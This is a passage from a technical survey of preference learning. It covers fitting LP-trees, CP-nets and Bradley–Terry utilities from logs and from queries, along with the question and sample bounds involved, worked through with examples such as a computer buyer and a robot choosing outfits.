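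In the other five classes, finding a tree that fits takes polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of attributes and comparisons. The algorithm splits the tree only when undecided comparisons remain on both sides, so the tree never has more leaves than there are comparisons in the log. With 30 attributes and 1,000 comparisons, it has at most 30,000 nodes, while a full conditional tree would have more than a billion.

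For the sixth class, Booth and colleagues prove that deciding whether any tree fits is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They start from a problem that Lang and Mengin had already proved NP-complete, which is to choose one better value for each attribute so that the winner of every comparison has the better value on at least one attribute where the two options differ. Booth and colleagues then add an extra attribute for each comparison, with the same value in both options. The extra attributes can't determine a winner, but a tree can use them to give each comparison its own branch, where the first original attribute is one on which the winner has the better value. A tree that fits the recorded comparisons therefore exists exactly when the original problem has a solution.

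The hardness matters little for small catalogues. The greedy algorithm works again if the better value of each attribute is given, so the system can run it once for every possible set of better values. This takes at most 1,024 runs for ten two-valued attributes, but could take over a billion for thirty.

### When no tree fits every comparison

If the buyer chose the yellow laptop on Monday and the otherwise identical black one on Tuesday, no LP-tree agrees with both choices, and the greedy algorithm fails no matter how many other comparisons fit. Finding the tree that disagrees with the fewest comparisons is computationally hard. Booth and colleagues prove that deciding whether some tree disagrees with at most k comparisons is NP-complete in all six classes. Schmitt and Martignon had already proved this for the simplest class, where the better value of every attribute is known and only a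 single order of importance has to be found.

Liu and Truszczynski (2016), in *Learning Partial Lexicographic Preference Trees and Forests over Multi-Valued Attributes*, use a greedy method that tolerates mistakes. At each node, the method chooses the attribute and preference that decide the most comparisons correctly, then drops every comparison the node decides, correctly or not. Its accuracy was within two percentage points of that of an exact search on ten of twelve data sets.

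However, the tolerant method can make mistakes on a log that a tree fits perfectly. Suppose a buyer ranks four laptops in this order: yellow with a writer, black with a writer, yellow with a read-only drive, black with a read-only drive. The log compares each laptop with the next one down. A preference for yellow gets two of the three comparisons right and one wrong, while a preference for writers gets one right and none wrong. The tolerant method chooses yellow because it gets more comparisons right, and makes one mistake. The strict algorithm puts drive at the root and colour below it, and fits all three. So it makes sense to run the strict algorithm first and use the tolerant one only if the strict one fails.

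### Learning CP-nets from a log

A CP-net ranks two options only if a chain of single-attribute improvements connects them, so even checking whether a given network is consistent with the recorded comparisons can be slow. *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees* (Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou, 2009) proves that learning a CP-net from such comparisons is intractable, even under several simplifying assumptions.

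The computer buyer's fifth choice illustrates the difficulty. She chose a black desktop with a writer over a yellow one with a read-only drive. Starting from the yellow desktop, one possible chain changes the colour first and then the drive, and another changes the drive first. If her preference about drives may depend on colour, the comparison implies that she prefers a writer on black desktops or on yellow ones, but not which. Two options that differ in six attributes allow 720 different orders of change, and a learner has to find rules that explain all the comparisons in the log at once.

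Dimopoulos and colleagues also have a positive result for comparisons they call transparent, which include all swaps. Given a set of transparent comparisons, their algorithm finds a CP-net that implies every one of them.

Swaps are easier to fit because each one constrains a single rule. If the buyer picks a yellow laptop over a black one with the same drive, the network's colour table must rank yellow above black in that situation. A learner can therefore build an acyclic network one attribute at a time, adding an attribute once those already in the network can explain all its swaps. For the computer buyer, it can add type first, and then colour with type as its parent. The learner never has to backtrack, because each attribute it adds only gives the remaining ones more possible parents. With ten attributes and a limit of two parents each, it tries at most 46 sets of parents whenever it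 tests an attribute.

Dimopoulos and colleagues prove that their algorithm is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learner. Given enough random comparisons from one source, it very probably produces a network that correctly predicts most new comparisons from that source.

A counting argument gives a sufficient number of swaps. A network that gets more than 10% of swaps wrong has less than a 0.9^m chance of agreeing with m random ones. Multiplying this by the number of possible networks gives an upper limit on the chance that any such network agrees with the whole log. With ten two-valued attributes, 95 swaps bring that chance below 5% if no attribute has a parent. If each attribute has at most one parent, 374 are enough, and if each has at most two, 638 are enough. These figures assume error-free answers and a buyer whose preferences form such a network. Michael and Papageorgiou later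 ran the first experiments on passive CP-net learning in *An Empirical Investigation of Ceteris Paribus Learnability*.

### Fitting a linear utility

With a linear utility and the Bradley–Terry model, contradictory answers are no obstacle, because the model expects people to choose the worse option some of the time. The usual way to fit it is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. If x(o) lists the features of an outcome o and w lists the weights, the system maximises

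L(w) = Σ log [1 / (1 + e^−w·(x(winner) − x(loser)))]

where the sum runs over all the comparisons in the log. As *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility* (2026) points out, this is logistic regression, a standard statistical method that most data-analysis software includes.

Suppose the log contains 100 comparisons between computers that differ only in colour, and the buyer picked yellow 70 times. The best weight for yellow is ln(70/30), or about 0.85, because it predicts a 70% chance that the buyer picks yellow. With several attributes, the software starts from a guess and adjusts all the weights repeatedly. Each comparison moves the weights towards the winner's features, and by more if the current model gave that answer a low probability. The search can't get stuck on a lower peak of L(w), because there are none. At the best weights, the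 predicted number of yellow wins among pairs that differ in colour equals the number in the log, and the same holds for every other attribute.

A model is harder to fit to a perfectly consistent buyer's choices than to an inconsistent buyer's. If yellow wins all 100 comparisons, every increase in its weight makes the recorded choices more probable, so no finite weight is best. Statisticians call this problem separation. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* describes the same problem when each item has its own utility and one item beats every opponent.

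One remedy is to cap the size of the weights, though someone has to choose the cap in advance. Another is a ridge penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the squared weights from L(w). With a penalty of half the squared weight, ten yellow wins out of ten give a weight of 1.63 and a predicted 84% chance of yellow next time. A hundred out of a hundred give 3.36 and 97%. The penalty always keeps the weights finite, but *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators* warns that this does not make the data informative. For example, if no comparison in the log involves different drives, the penalised weight for a writer is zero only because there is no evidence, but it could be mistaken for indifference.

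### When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

The computer buyer's colour preference depends on the type of machine, so no linear utility describes her. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove what maximum likelihood finds in such cases. As the log grows, the fitted model approaches the member of its family whose predicted probabilities are closest to the person's real ones. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the buyer prefers a to b with probability p and the model predicts q, the divergence for that pair is

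p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

and the fit minimises its average over all pairs, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the log.

This weighting can reverse the result. Suppose she chooses yellow over black 90% of the time for laptops and 10% of the time for desktops. If half the colour swaps in the log are between laptops and half between desktops, yellow wins 50% of them and gets a weight of zero, as if she didn't care about colour. If 80% are between laptops, yellow wins 74% and gets a weight of about 1.05. The model then predicts that she will choose a yellow desktop over a black one 74% of the time, when she does so 10% of the time. If 80% are between desktops, the weight becomes about −1.05, even though her preferences are the same in all three cases.

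Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data. They created two sets of choice probabilities with the same closest Bradley–Terry model, one that satisfied the model exactly and one that did not. After 131,072 comparisons from each set, both fits were close to the same target scores. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the set that satisfied the model and 6.6 for the other.

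Giving every computer its own utility would solve the problem with colour, but the Bradley–Terry model would still require the odds to multiply along a chain. If a buyer chooses the yellow laptop over the black laptop with odds of 3 to 1, and the black laptop over the black desktop with odds of 2 to 1, the model requires odds of 6 to 1 for the yellow laptop over the black desktop. Preferences that run in a circle break this rule. If someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, each 70% of the time, and the log contains the three pairs equally often, the fitted utilities are all equal and every prediction is 50%. According to *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026), such distortion is most severe when the data record only who won and not by how much.

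Pukdee and colleagues also show that data follow a Bradley–Terry model with a separate score for each option if winners and losers are drawn independently from two distributions. An option's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among the winners to its probability among the losers. For instance, an option that makes up 20% of winners and 5% of losers scores ln 4, or about 1.39. The researchers warn that the model may be wrong for language-model data in which someone produced the preferred response by editing the rejected one, because the two responses are then not independent.

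### Logs of purchases alone

Many shops record what customers bought but not what they turned down, so their logs contain no comparisons. Fargier, Gimenez and Mengin (2018), in *Learning Lexicographic Preference Trees from Positive Examples*, assume that people are more likely to end up with an option the higher they rank it. They look for the LP-tree that gives the sold items the best average rank.

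Finding the best unconditional tree for two-valued attributes only takes counting. The preferred value of each attribute is the one that sold more, and the attributes are ordered by that value's share of sales, largest first. If 90 of 100 computers sold were laptops, 80 had a writer and 70 were yellow, the best tree puts type first, then drive, then colour. The computers sold then have an average rank of 2.1 out of 8, and swapping drive and colour would raise it to 2.2. For conditional trees, Fargier and colleagues repeat the counting within each branch and split a branch only if enough sales remain on each side. They tested the method on 27,088 car sales from Renault.

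In *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*, Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022) prove that the number of sales needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. For an unconditional tree on ten two-valued attributes, by their formula, about 11,000 sales are enough to be 95% sure that the average rank of purchases differs from the best possible by at most 10% of the catalogue's size. For 100 attributes, about 15,000 are enough. The number also grows with the square of the number of leaves, so conditional trees can need far more. They conjecture that the general problem of finding the best tree is NP-hard, but finding the best unconditional tree takes polynomial time, even when attributes have more than two values.

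All of this depends on better-ranked options selling more often. Fargier and colleagues acknowledge that people may buy something other than their favourite because of advertising, because they can't take in all the options or because the one they want is unavailable. Occasional purchases like these do little harm if the overall pattern still holds. But if a shop stocks three black laptops for every yellow one, black may sell more even among customers who prefer yellow, and the counting method would then learn the wrong colour preference.

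## Asking questions to identify a structured model exactly

A system that chooses its own questions doesn't depend on what a shop happened to stock or record. If the buyer never answers wrongly and her preferences have the form the system assumes, it can keep asking until only one model fits all her answers. For LP-trees, known procedures need close to the minimum number of questions given by the counting bound. For CP-nets, the number of questions depends heavily on whether the buyer also corrects the system's mistakes.

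### Halving the candidates in an LP-tree

Dombi, Imreh and Vincze's *Learning lexicographic orders* (2007) studied the simplest LP-trees, where the better value of every attribute is given and the system only has to find a single order of importance. Booth and colleagues extend their procedure to the other five classes.

Suppose there are four attributes, A, B, C and D. The system asks the person to choose between two outcomes, one with the better values of A and B and the other with the better values of C and D. The outcomes differ on every attribute, so the most important attribute decides between them. If the person picks the first outcome, that attribute must be A or B. The system then asks about two outcomes that have the same values of C and D, one with the better value of A and the other with the better value of B.

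Each question halves the candidates, so finding the most important of n attributes takes log₂ n questions, rounded up. That is 4 for ten attributes and 10 for a thousand. To find the second most important, the system gives both outcomes the same value on the most important attribute and repeats the search among the rest. With ten attributes, finding the whole order takes at most 25 questions. The counting bound is 22, and the difference comes from rounding up at every step.

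These questions can be hard to answer. With ten attributes, the person must first weigh five advantages against five others. If importance is unconditional, the system can ask easier questions by adding attributes to the order one at a time, using binary search to place each one. Each question then involves a trade-off between only two attributes, and the maximum number of questions is still 25.

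The halving questions also require outcomes with the right mix of values. Suppose a shop could show only machines that each have one good feature. Every question would then compare one feature with one other, and finding the most important of ten would take nine questions instead of four. For a thousand features, it would take 999 instead of ten. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) studies this kind of gap in general. In one example, a learner must classify points in a plane by which side of an unknown straight line they fall on. If it may ask only about points from a given sample, the number of questions can grow in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the error it will accept, but if it may ask about any point, the number grows only with log(1/ε). In the difficult samples, the points lie along a curve and the line separates just one of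 them from the rest. A question about any other point on the curve only rules out that point, but questions about points elsewhere can locate the line.

### Learning the rest of the tree

Usually the system doesn't know the better values either. Booth and colleagues add one preliminary question at each node, which compares an outcome with its opposite on the remaining attributes. For the computer buyer, this could be a yellow laptop with a writer against a black desktop with a read-only drive. The most important attribute decides her choice, so if she picks the laptop, it must have the better value of that attribute. That value is laptop if the attribute is type, yellow if it is colour, and writer if it is drive. The system can therefore treat all three values as better while it searches for the most important attribute.

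The system next asks her to choose between a black laptop with a read-only drive and a yellow desktop with a writer. She picks the laptop again, so the system puts type at the root. Her other preferences may depend on type, so it continues separately for laptops and desktops.

Among laptops, she prefers a yellow one with a drive that can write to a black one with a read-only drive, and a yellow one with a read-only drive to a black one with a drive that can write. Colour is therefore the second attribute, and she prefers yellow. Two more questions, one about yellow laptops and one about black laptops, identify the drive she prefers for each colour.

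Among desktops, she also prefers yellow with a writer to black with a read-only drive. The system provisionally treats yellow as better, which is wrong for desktops. This does no harm, because her next choice, black with a writer over yellow with a read-only drive, shows that the drive, not the colour, determined both answers. Two questions about colour, one for each drive, then show that she prefers black.

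The system identified her tree in ten questions. It needs at most 11 for any LP-tree on three attributes, which is the smallest number the counting bound allows. Sorting her computers also took up to 11 questions, but only the system's procedure works for all 1,536 LP-tree rankings.

With ten attributes, the procedure stays close to the counting bound in every class:

| Local preferences | Importance | Counting bound | Most questions the procedure asks |
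|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Unconditional | 22 | 25 |
| Unconditional | Unconditional | 32 | 35 |
| Fixed | Conditional | 747 | 832 |
| Unconditional | Conditional | 757 | 842 |
| Conditional | Unconditional | 1,045 | 1,048 |
| Conditional | Conditional | 1,770 | 1,855 |

The number of questions depends more on the model class the designer chose than on the person's preferences. Someone with unconditional preferences would still have to answer at least 1,023 questions if the system allowed a fully conditional tree, because the system must ask at least one question at every node to rule out an exception there.

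### Repairing a CP-net after each correction

Koriche and Zanuttini describe an algorithm for learning acyclic CP-nets. The number of questions it asks depends mainly on how complicated the person's preferences are. It starts with an empty network, which predicts nothing, and waits for a counterexample in the form of a swap, such as when Susan changes one item of the outfit her robot has laid out.

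If the network has no rule for the preference Susan has just shown, the algorithm adds one. The rule's conditions are the current values of the parents the algorithm has found so far for that attribute. The algorithm also stores the outfit she chose as the rule's "support".

If an existing rule predicts the opposite preference, that rule is too general, and the attribute must have a parent that the network is missing. The algorithm finds the parent by asking questions, then adds a condition on it to every rule in the table, taking the parent's value from each rule's support. It does the same if the network predicts a preference where the person has none, except that it adds no new rule.

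The search for a missing parent starts with two outfits, one in which Susan prefers a red shirt and one in which she prefers a white shirt. If one outfit is turned into the other by changing one garment at a time, her preferred shirt must change at some step, and the garment changed at that step is a parent. The robot asks about an outfit halfway along, keeps the half in which the preference changes, and repeats, so it doesn't need to ask about every step.

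Suppose the robot knows only that Susan prefers a black jacket to a white one. On the first evening, the white trousers are dirty, so the robot lays out a black jacket and black trousers. It has no rule about shirts and happens to choose white. Susan changes to the red shirt. The robot adds the unconditional rule "red over white" and stores the outfit.

On the second evening, the black trousers are dirty. The robot lays out a black jacket, white trousers and, following its new rule, a red shirt. Susan changes to the white shirt. Her shirt preferences on the two evenings are now opposite, and the next morning the robot asks her about mixtures of the two outfits. It lists the attributes in the order coat, hat, jacket, trousers, shirt, shoes.

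1. With the coat, hat and jacket from the first evening and the trousers and shoes from the second, would she prefer the red shirt? She says no.
2. With the trousers from the first evening as well, would she prefer the red shirt? She says yes.

Only the trousers changed between the two questions, so they are a parent of the shirt. The robot replaces its rule with two rules, a red shirt with black trousers and a white shirt with white trousers.

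Koriche and Zanuttini end the example there, but the network is still incomplete. Susan's choice of shirt also depends on the jacket, which the search could not discover because the jacket was black on both evenings. Suppose only the white jacket and white trousers are clean on a third evening. The robot lays out a white shirt, and Susan changes it for a red one because the jacket and trousers match. A search between the second and third evenings takes three questions and identifies the jacket. The robot then needs only a rule for a white jacket with black trousers and a rule that she prefers black trousers to white. Learning her whole network from nothing takes six corrections and five questions.

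### How the cost grows

Koriche and Zanuttini prove that the algorithm never adds a false parent, and that it learns at least one rule or parent that belongs in the person's network from every counterexample. It therefore needs at most s + 1 equivalence queries, including one to confirm the answer, where s is the number of rules plus arrows in the smallest network that represents her preferences. It also needs at most e × ⌈log₂ n⌉ membership queries, where e is the number of arrows in that network, n is the number of attributes, and the brackets mean rounding up.

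Susan's network has six rules and two arrows, so with six attributes the robot needs at most nine equivalence queries and 2 × 3 = 6 membership queries. With 1,000 attributes, it would still need at most nine equivalence queries, and the limit on membership queries would rise only to 2 × 10 = 20. No method can always single out one attribute among 1,000 with fewer than ten yes-or-no answers, so the search for each parent has little room for improvement.

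An algorithm is attribute-efficient if its number of queries grows at most polynomially with the size of the person's network and with the logarithm of the total number of attributes.

The query limits are higher when the network is dense. With ten attributes, at most two parents each and as many arrows as possible, a CP-net has 35 rules and 17 arrows. The limits are then 68 membership queries, which would fit into a 20-minute session, and 53 equivalence queries. A customer might tolerate 68 questions more readily than 52 wrong predictions.

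For the person who wants an optional extra only if ten conditions all hold, the algorithm needs a separate correction for each of the table's 1,024 rules. Koriche and Zanuttini considered whether the work needed could depend instead on the size of a shorter description of the table. For networks that may leave some preferences out, they prove that this would be at least as hard as learning an arbitrary DNF formula (a list of alternatives, each a set of conditions that must all hold) from the same kinds of queries. Learning DNF formulas this way was already a long-standing open problem when they wrote.

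### Corrections that involve several attributes

Susan's corrections to her outfits are swaps, but the options in a list often differ in several attributes at once. Koriche and Zanuttini give a second algorithm that accepts comparisons between such options, provided the network is tree-structured, meaning that no attribute has more than one parent.

In their example, the robot is booking a flight to a conference. It knows only that Susan would rather leave one day before the conference than two. Its list starts with a night flight in economy, but she books the second option, a day flight in business class, because she wants a day flight and the list has none in economy. She prefers economy during the day and business at night, so it would be a mistake to conclude from her choice that she likes business class on day flights.

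The two flights differ in class and departure time, so the robot asks about each attribute separately. For class, it takes an itinerary and its exact opposite and asks which class she would prefer in each. This takes four yes-or-no questions, two per itinerary, because she might have no preference. A single parent must have different values in the two itineraries, so if her preference were the same in both, class would have no parent. Her answers differ, and three more questions identify departure time as the parent. The robot then asks seven questions about departure time and finds that it depends on the departure day, which it already knows about. After one booking and 14 questions, the robot has complete tables for both class and departure time.

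This algorithm needs at most r + 1 equivalence queries and 4r + e × ⌈log₂ n⌉ membership queries, where r is the number of relevant attributes, e is the number of arrows, and n is the total number of attributes. The flight example has six attributes, four of them relevant, and three arrows, so it needs at most 5 equivalence queries and 25 membership queries.

Both algorithms use observed choices to detect that the model is wrong and questions to find out how to repair it. Koriche and Zanuttini's examples show why observed choices are an imperfect substitute for equivalence queries. If the black jacket is always clean, the robot will never lay out the white one, so Susan will never have a reason to correct its rules about shirts with white jackets. The robot can keep choosing good outfits without having identified her preferences exactly.

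Alanazi and colleagues go further and see no reasonable use for equivalence queries in preference elicitation. They argue that a shop wants to recommend the best product, while an equivalence query tests predictions about arbitrary pairs. Their conclusion seems too strong for a robot that gets a correction whenever it chooses the wrong outfit, but their argument is a good reason to ask what a system could learn from membership queries alone.

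### Learning a CP-net from questions alone

Alanazi and colleagues' algorithm for tree-structured networks examines every attribute in turn, without waiting for a mistake. They first assume that the person has a preference in every swap. For two-valued attributes, the steps are:

1. Ask which value of the attribute the person prefers in two opposite contexts, in which every other attribute takes different values.
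2. If the answers agree, record that the attribute has no parent.
3. If they differ, find its parent by binary search, as in the evening-dress example.

In the computer buyer's CP-net, colour depends on type. The buyer prefers yellow for a laptop with a writer but black for a desktop with a read-only drive, so colour must depend on either type or drive. The system asks about a laptop with a read-only drive, and she prefers yellow again. Changing the drive made no difference, so colour's parent is type. Two questions about type and two about drive show that neither has a parent, which completes the network after seven questions.

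For n two-valued attributes and e arrows, the algorithm needs at most about 2n + e log₂ n questions. With ten attributes and nine arrows, this comes to 56 if each search is rounded up to four questions, compared with 76 for Koriche and Zanuttini's tree algorithm. Alanazi and colleagues say that their method halves the number of membership queries, but it halves only the first term, from 4n to 2n. The saving also depends on the person always being able to choose. If she may have no preference, Alanazi and colleagues ask every question in both directions, which doubles their count.

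Attributes with more values require more questions. If each attribute has four values instead of two, the system has to sort the values in four contexts rather than make one comparison in each of two contexts. Sorting four values takes up to five comparisons, so the system may need 20 questions per attribute before it starts looking for that attribute's parents.

Two opposite contexts are not enough when an attribute can have two parents. Susan prefers a red shirt with a black jacket and black trousers, and also with a white jacket and white trousers. The tree algorithm would ask about those two outfits, get the same answer twice and conclude that neither the jacket nor the trousers matter.

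For networks with up to k parents per attribute, Alanazi and colleagues therefore use more contexts. They choose a set in which any k of the other attributes appear in every possible combination of values, which mathematicians call a universal set. Suppose the robot considers only the jacket, trousers and shoes as possible parents of the shirt, with at most two parents allowed. Four contexts are enough:

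| Jacket | Trousers | Shoes | Susan's preferred shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Heels | Red |
| White | Black | Flats | White |
| Black | White | Flats | White |
| White | White | Heels | Red |

From these answers alone, the robot might wrongly conclude that she wears red with heels and white with flats. The algorithm avoids this by testing the possible parents separately. The first two outfits differ in jacket and shoes, so the algorithm changes only the jacket from the first outfit and asks about a white jacket, black trousers and heels. Susan prefers white, so the jacket must be a parent.

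The algorithm then divides the answers by jacket colour. The two outfits with a black jacket have different preferred shirts, so the shirt must have another parent, either the trousers or the shoes. The algorithm asks about a black jacket, white trousers and heels, and she prefers the white shirt. The trousers are therefore the second parent. The limit is two parents, so the robot can stop looking and read all four shirt rules from the original answers. It has asked six questions about the shirt.

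The general method takes about nU + e log₂ n questions, where U is the number of contexts in the smallest universal set. For ten attributes with at most two parents each, six contexts are enough. The system asks 60 questions to cover them and at most 60 more to find the parents, which just fits into a 20-minute session. Alanazi and colleagues compare their method with an earlier bound by Chevaleyre and colleagues, which grows in proportion to k × n^(k+1) × 2^(k−1). Ignoring constant factors, that bound is 4,000 questions for the same case.

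### The teaching dimension

Alanazi and colleagues calculate the teaching dimension of CP-nets to judge how close these algorithms are to the best possible. A teaching set for a model is a set of examples, with their correct answers, that fits that model and no other in its class. The teaching dimension of a model is the size of its smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of a class is the largest teaching dimension of any model in it.

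No learner that relies on membership queries can guarantee using fewer questions than the teaching dimension. Once the learner is certain of the model, the answers it has collected rule out all the others, so they form a teaching set. Even a learner that guessed the model correctly would need a teaching set to confirm it.

The teaching dimension can be much larger than the counting bound or the VC dimension. Suppose a shopper likes at most one of 1,000 machines, and a system can ask about one machine at a time. There are 1,001 possibilities, so the counting bound is ten questions, and the VC dimension is 1. If she likes a machine, that single example identifies her preferences, but if she likes none, the system must ask about all 1,000 to be sure. The teaching dimension is the worst case, so it is 1,000.

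Identifying a CP-net is similarly difficult because the system must rule out exceptions. Alanazi and colleagues illustrate this with networks on three attributes, which have 12 possible swaps. If the class allows any number of parents, a network with all three possible arrows and seven rules has a teaching set of only seven swaps. One of their simpler networks, with a single arrow, needs ten. A network with no arrows needs all 12, because any swap left out might be the one where the person's preference differs. With ten attributes and no limit on parents, a system would have to ask about all 5,120 swaps in the worst case.

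Limiting the number of parents avoids this. For complete tree-structured networks with n two-valued attributes, the teaching dimension is exactly 2n, so with ten attributes, any method based on membership queries about swaps needs at least 20 questions in the worst case. Alanazi and colleagues' algorithm needs at most 56, and it uses all the extra questions to find parents. If each attribute can have up to two parents, the numbers are 60 and 120. For any fixed limit of two or more parents, both the lower bound and the algorithm's maximum number of questions grow in proportion to n log n, so the algorithm is within a constant factor of the best possible.

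These comparisons work because a given set of attributes has only finitely many CP-nets. Wang and Dughmi show that a natural extension of the teaching dimension does not fully explain which infinite classes a learner can learn quickly by constructing its own questions. They instead propose a measure based on halving the set of candidates, and conjecture that it correctly identifies these classes.

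### Attributes that don't matter

The teaching dimension also explains why the algorithms of Alanazi and colleagues are not attribute-efficient. If someone has no preferences about any attribute, the correct CP-net is empty and has size zero, but a system that only asks questions must check every attribute to establish this. With n two-valued attributes, this takes at least 2n yes-or-no questions, one in each direction for each attribute.

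Comparing outcomes that differ on many attributes at once wouldn't help. If the person cares only about colour, a CP-net can rank two machines that differ only in colour. Two machines that also differ on an attribute with no rule are incomparable, because no chain of improvements can change that attribute. A "no" to a question about outcomes that differ on many attributes is therefore consistent with the empty network and with every network that has just one rule.

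For Susan's preferences about evening clothes, the maximum numbers of queries are as follows, if the method that uses only membership queries allows two parents per attribute and the possibility of no preference:

| | 6 attributes | 1,000 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Koriche and Zanuttini, equivalence queries | 9 | 9 |
| Koriche and Zanuttini, membership queries | 6 | 20 |
| Alanazi and colleagues, membership queries | 84 | 28,040 |

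At ten seconds each, 28,040 questions would take about 78 hours. Finding the shirt's two parents takes at most 40 of those questions. The other 28,000 cover every attribute in 14 contexts and both directions, mainly to establish that Susan doesn't care about 997 of the attributes. Koriche and Zanuttini's robot never has to ask about those 997, because Susan never corrects them.

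## What recorded comparisons cannot reveal

Susan's robot learned from both questions and corrections. A shop with only a log can learn only from the comparisons it contains, which can be a serious disadvantage even when just one number is unknown. Suppose every laptop has a score between 0 and 1 for speed and another for battery life, and a buyer's utility is w × speed + (1 − w) × battery life. The shop wants to narrow w, her trade-off weight, to an interval of width 0.01.

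Every comparison between a faster laptop and a longer-lasting one has a tipping point, the value of w at which her choice switches. If one machine has 0.4 points more speed and the other has 0.6 points more battery life, she picks the faster one if w is above 0.6 and the other one if w is below 0.6. A shop that can ask questions starts with a pair whose tipping point is 0.5, then moves to 0.25 or 0.75, depending on her answer. Each answer halves the interval that contains w, so seven questions are enough to narrow it to a width of about 0.008 (1/2⁷).

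Suppose the shop has a log of comparisons whose tipping points fall at random between 0 and 1. Only the nearest tipping point on each side of w matters, and with n comparisons the average distance between those two is about 2/(n + 1). The shop needs about 200 comparisons to bring that average down to 0.01, or about 475 to be 95% sure that the distance is no more than 0.01. To narrow the interval to 0.001, it would need ten questions if it could choose them, or about 2,000 random comparisons on average.

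In *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, Dasgupta uses the same kind of example to show that the shop needs answers to only a few of its recorded pairs. If it has 200 pairs without answers, it can sort them by tipping point and find the right gap by binary search with at most eight questions. If a buyer answered all 200, the shop could have worked out at least 192 of the answers from the other eight.

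### Counterexamples that rule out almost nothing

For CP-nets, the gap can be far larger. Koriche and Zanuttini prove that no algorithm can always identify a CP-net from a polynomial number of equivalence queries alone. In their proof, an adversary answers each proposed network with the least helpful valid counterexample.

Suppose a computer comes with 20 optional extras, and the buyer's preferences form a chain. She always wants the first extra. She wants each later extra if the one before it is installed, and otherwise has no preference about it. The learner is given all this but not the order of the chain, which leaves 20! (about 2.4 quintillion) possible orders.

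The learner proposes a network. If it implies that some machine with ten or more extras is better than the bare machine, a chain of improvements must lead from the bare machine to that one. Each step adds or removes one extra, so the chain includes a machine with exactly ten. The adversary replies that the buyer does not prefer this ten-extra machine to the bare one. That rules out only the orders that begin with those ten extras, which are 1 in 184,756 of the candidates (the number of ways to choose 10 extras from 20). If the network has no such implication, the adversary replies that the buyer prefers the machine with all 20 extras to the bare one. This is true for every order, so it rules out none.

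After 1,000 wrong proposals, more than 99% of the orders are still possible. Narrowing them to one takes at least 184,756 proposals with 20 extras, and about 138 billion with 40. Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm for tree-structured networks, which also uses membership queries, needs at most 175 membership queries and 21 equivalence queries for 20 extras.

Restricting the adversary to swaps doesn't help in general, even though its comparisons in this proof involve ten or more differences at once. Koriche and Zanuttini's second construction has one extra that the buyer wants only if all of several other features are present. With 1,024 attributes, the proof uses ten such features, and there are about 3.3 × 10²³ ways to choose them. If the learner proposes a network with at most about a million rules and arrows, any rule in it for wanting the extra can have at most 20 conditions. The adversary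 picks a machine that satisfies the rule and has only 20 of the other features, and replies that the buyer doesn't want the extra on it. This rules out only the sets of ten that lie entirely within those 20, which are fewer than one in a quintillion of the candidates.

### Why random data are easier

This is compatible with the result of Dimopoulos and colleagues that a system can learn CP-nets passively from swaps. They assume random data and accept an approximately correct model, whereas the proof assumes an adversary and requires the exact network.

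If each feature is present in half of all machines, independently of the others, then all the conditions of the buyer with ten conditions hold in only 1 machine in 1,024. A model that predicts she never wants the extra contains none of those conditions but is still right in 99.9% of random comparisons about it, so a learner that only needs to be approximately correct can stop at that model.

Random data would eventually identify the conditions too. Whenever she chooses the extra, all ten required features must be present, while about half of the 1,013 irrelevant ones are missing and can be ruled out. After 17 such choices, there is less than a 1% chance that any irrelevant feature is left. Collecting those 17 choices takes about 17,000 random comparisons about the extra, far fewer than an adversary could force.

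The chain of 20 extras is easier still to learn. The counting argument for passive learning from swaps applies to any finite set of candidates, and here the candidates are the 20! possible orders of the extras. After 431 random swaps, we can be 95% sure that every order consistent with them mispredicts at most 10% of new swaps from the same source.

### Good predictions from unknown weights

Even without an adversary, a learner can predict the comparisons that a linear utility produces and still fail to identify its weights. Ge and colleagues consider m features, each scored from 0 to 1, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

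Passive learning works for prediction if the buyer's answers are error-free. Subtracting one option's features from the other's gives a list of m differences, which we can treat as a point in m-dimensional space. The buyer's weights define a flat boundary through the origin, and her answer depends only on which side of it the point lies. Learning such a boundary from random examples is a standard problem with a known solution. Ge and colleagues give a formula in which the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to (m + log(1/δ))/ε, where ε is the acceptable share of wrong predictions and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The formula holds for any source of pairs, provided the pairs to be predicted come from the same source.

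Recorded comparisons may not reveal a buyer's weights. Suppose one laptop in every recorded pair is better on all features, as might happen if customers only ever compare this year's model with last year's. Since no weight is negative, every possible buyer picks the better laptop. This makes the next choice from the same source trivial to predict, but it also means the log is the same whoever produced it. One buyer might care only about speed and another only about battery life. Their weights are √2 apart, so any estimate is at least 0.7 away from one of them, however long the log is.

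A less extreme log has a milder form of the same problem. In the example with one weight, suppose w is 0.6 and the shop never stocked a pair with a tipping point between 0.3 and 0.8. Even a million comparisons would narrow w only to that interval. The shop would predict choices between its current machines perfectly, but its predictions could be badly wrong for a new model whose tipping points fall in that interval.

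### Halving with five features

If the system can construct its own pairs, Ge and colleagues show that about m log(√m/ε) error-free answers are enough to recover the weights, up to a constant factor. Here ε is the distance between the estimated and true weights. (They define the error as the squared distance, but their proofs bound the distance itself.)

Because the weights add up to 1, only m − 1 of them are free to vary. The algorithm works through m − 1 perpendicular directions one at a time. In each direction, it finds the middle of the range of weights that are still possible, builds a pair of options that would be equally preferred at that point, and keeps the half of the range that agrees with the answer. It moves to the next direction when the range is no wider than 2ε/√(m − 1). At the end, the weights lie in a cube with sides of that length, so they are at most ε from its centre.

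Suppose the five features are speed, battery life, screen, lightness and cheapness, and the target distance is 0.01. There are four directions, and the cube's sides must be at most 0.01. No two sets of weights are more than √2 apart, so eight halvings in each direction are enough, or 32 questions in total. A target of 0.1 takes 16 questions, and 0.001 takes 44.

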